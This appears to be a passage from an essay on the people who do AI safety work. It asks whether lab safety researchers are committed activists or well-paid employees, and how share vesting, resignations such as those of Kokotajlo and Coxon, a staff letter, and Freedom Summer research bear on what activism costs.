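A safety researcher at a laboratory may be taking part in a movement or just doing a well-paid job. OpenAI tells candidates for its agent safety team that they "don't need prior safety or alignment experience", and it welcomes people who have only recently decided that safety matters. The pay is about the same as for other research and comes from investors and customers. An engineer who moves to such a team may change only projects, and so give up nothing for the cause.

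Biographical availability would also explain little. OpenAI's benefits for research staff include family medical insurance and up to 24 weeks of paid parental leave, so the job suits a parent about as well as any other demanding job in San Francisco. If personal constraints affect who joins AI safety work, laboratory safety teams should include more parents and mid-career people than fellowships do.

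Movements have long had paid staff, and Oliver found that paid neighbourhood activists were at least as committed as volunteers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, earned about $150,000 a year at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2020 to 2022, according to filings ProPublica publishes. If he belonged to the movement then, it would be odd to say he left it by taking a job on the same problem at a company.

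The wording of the advertisements can't settle the matter, because both companies appeal to purpose, one of Wilson's three kinds of incentive, when they hire for work that makes models more capable. Anthropic's pre-training advertisement seeks people with "ambitious goals for AI safety", and OpenAI wants people on its training team who are motivated by deploying models safely.

Choices between the cause and higher pay would be better evidence of how much people care about the cause. Someone who chooses to work on misalignment rather than reasoning at OpenAI, for the same salary, may have only a mild preference for the subject. Someone who gives up $100,000 a year to study monitoring instead of training must care more about it or find the work much more interesting. It would also help to know whether people would take a government salary to continue the work, and how they react when their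 employer does something they think is dangerous.

Donations might also provide some evidence. Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of shares, so it could compare how much safety staff and other staff give. But many people outside the movement are generous, and the causes employees support would matter as much as the amount.

The answer probably differs among people on the same team. An engineer who took the job because it was open and well paid isn't a recruit to the cause on the first day, but may become one after a year of working alongside people who worry about AI safety.

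### How pay makes leaving expensive

Companies usually promise shares to new employees and deliver the shares in instalments, which is called vesting. Employees who leave early lose their unvested shares, the ones they have not yet received.

Suppose a safety researcher earns $400,000 a year and has $1 million in shares that vest over the next two years. She used to work on reasoning models at the same salary, so joining the safety team cost her nothing. Leaving for METR on equal pay would cost her the $1 million. Leaving for a federal job at $195,000 would also cost her $205,000 a year in salary. If she stayed and objected in public, and this carried a 2% chance of dismissal, her expected loss on the shares would be $20,000.

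A more generous offer would have made her more likely to join and would also make her less likely to leave. Even if a child and a mortgage didn't stop her from taking a job at $400,000, they might stop her from giving it up. So in laboratories, personal constraints may explain who stays quiet better than who joins.

High pay may also make it easier for people who live cheaply to resign on principle. Someone who saves half of a laboratory salary for three years could live on the savings for a long time, which a researcher on $70,000 probably couldn't. But high pay may make resigning harder for people whose expenses have risen to match it.

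### Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. By his own estimate, his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and press reports later valued them at about $1.7 million.

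Vox published the terms in May 2024, prompting an outcry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. It also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his.

In McAdam's terms, Kokotajlo took a risk that never became a cost, but he expected to lose the money when he made his decision. He also had a family to think about, so his case, like Guido Reichstadter's, fits poorly with the idea that people act when they have little to lose.

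His case can't show how much the terms affected other people. Those who signed to keep their shares could not explain why, and OpenAI has not published how many people signed. Some of them may have had nothing critical to say. The reversal removed the threat to vested shares, but people who leave still give up their unvested shares, as is usual.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had worked there for four months, and employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, about two weeks after he would have reached six months.

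Nobody has published how many shares Coxon gave up. If Anthropic vests shares evenly over four years, six months would have earned him an eighth of the total, and he would still have lost the other seven-eighths by resigning in November. By not waiting, he gave up the eighth he could have earned by staying two more months in a job he thought was wrong. Waiting would have been easy to justify, so his timing is better evidence of his motives than the resignation alone.

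He also used it as evidence of his sincerity, telling Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The remark responds to the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. His lost shares are a costly signal, like frugality among the early effective altruists.

However, Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had spent three years at the two companies, so most of that time must have been at OpenAI. He criticised both and wanted them to coordinate, perhaps with a temporary pause, so he was hardly trying to raise the value of his shares. But he probably had far more financial security than Kokotajlo would have had without his OpenAI shares. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for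 years first, so they presumably left with their shares.

Coxon is closer to a recruit to AI safety than to someone leaving it, because he moved from pretraining models to warning about them. The move cost him a salary and shares, and the high pay in AI made that loss large. Based on the salary ranges alone, he might have joined a laboratory's safety team with little or no loss of pay, but he believed that neither company was acting responsibly.

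### Signing a letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* and kept their jobs, salaries and shares. Signing may have annoyed some managers, but a company that dismissed hundreds of researchers at once would lose them to its rivals.

Far more people signed than resigned, as we would expect if the cost of leaving matters, but the two groups may also disagree about what helps. A researcher who thinks her alignment work is useful has a reason to stay apart from her shares. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still in charge of alignment science at Anthropic, and added that the company had no plan yet. He took more risk than someone who signs alongside a thousand others, though a senior researcher whom rivals would gladly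 hire can probably bear that risk.

The letter also bears on the argument that low cost explains who joins. If the companies have only a planeload of safety staff, as Olson guessed, most of the signers must have been doing other work. They were worried enough to sign, and some could presumably have moved to a safety team at the same company for similar pay, yet they hadn't. Some may lack the right skills or think that slowing down matters more than safety research, and there may have been no vacancies. The salary gap is too small to be the main reason they stayed where they were.

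The companies have data that could clarify this, but none seems to have published it. They know how many people apply to move between safety and other teams, how large each team's share grants are, and how many people leave before their next shares vest. They also have some record of who has dependants from providing insurance and parental leave.

### Twenty years after Freedom Summer

The cost of a life in activism may take decades to appear, much longer than the cost of leaving a job. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), McAdam followed up 330 applicants to Freedom Summer. Of these, 212 had gone to Mississippi and 118 had withdrawn, according to a reader's summary, *McAdam, Doug. (1989) The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008).

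He knew from the application forms what both groups had been like before the summer, which is rare. *The biographical consequences of protest and activism* (Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac, 2016) reviewed 57 studies of how activism changes activists, and only six had any information from before the activism.

The volunteers remained more politically active than those who had withdrawn, especially if they stayed in touch with one another. They also started full-time work later and earned less. According to the summary, they earned less partly because they started late and partly because they looked for work in activism. Vestergren and colleagues add that the volunteers changed jobs more often.

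Accounts of their marriages differ. The summary reports that the two groups married at the same rate at first but that the volunteers later divorced more. Vestergren and colleagues cite the same article as finding that activists married later and more often stayed single. Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, which draws on McAdam's book, lists a lower marriage rate among the volunteers' sacrifices. All three accounts are consistent with the gap in marriage rates that McAdam found when he traced the two groups in the 1980s.

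Some of the difference may have existed before 1964, because the volunteers had done more activism than those who withdrew and may already have been heading for a different kind of life. But milder activism seems to have had a similar effect on families. In *Explaining the Political and Personal Consequences of Protest*, former protesters married later and were less likely to have children than people who had never protested, even after the study allowed for what made people likely to protest.

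Activism can therefore keep people unattached, as well as attract those who already are. If the same is true of AI safety, a survey that found few married people working in the field would partly reflect the work's effect on them. Luisa Rodriguez's decision to put off thinking about a second child is an example of how this might happen.

The Freedom Summer volunteers' loss of income is less likely to carry over to AI safety researchers. The volunteers looked for work in activism that paid badly, while a safety researcher at a laboratory earns more than most software engineers. Even early sacrifices may have paid off for some people, since a researcher on a non-profit salary in 2016 was gaining experience for which companies would later pay several times that salary. But people who spent a year on fellowships and failed applications before returning to ordinary software work may have lost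 both pay and seniority. Wynd Kaufmyn and the hunger strikers, whose activism involved jail or illness, are closer to the Freedom Summer volunteers.

McAdam also described a social cost. In a passage that Milan quotes in *Personal costs of activism*, he wrote that the volunteers had "remained idealists in a cynical age" as the political wave that had carried them receded. Public opinion has been moving towards AI safety's concerns, and most American voters now think AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI safety staff could still end up in the volunteers' position if their warnings turn out to be wrong or the public loses interest.

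Someone who expects a catastrophe by 2030 also has less reason to save for a pension or to have children soon. If they put these off and nothing happens by then, they can't get those years back. The Freedom Summer volunteers made sacrifices too, but probably few of them planned their lives around the possibility that there might not be much future.

No study has followed AI safety recruits for long enough to measure any of these costs, and most people in the field joined too recently for that to be possible. MATS could start one now by following the people who received offers for summer 2026 and those on its waiting list. Some people on the list may have received places later, but the rest wanted to join and couldn't, which makes them a better comparison group than the Freedom Summer applicants who changed their minds. The two groups would still differ, because mentors preferred the people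 with offers. Asking both groups every few years about their work, income, partners and children would show what people give up by starting early in AI safety, and whether those who never got a place at MATS entered the field another way.
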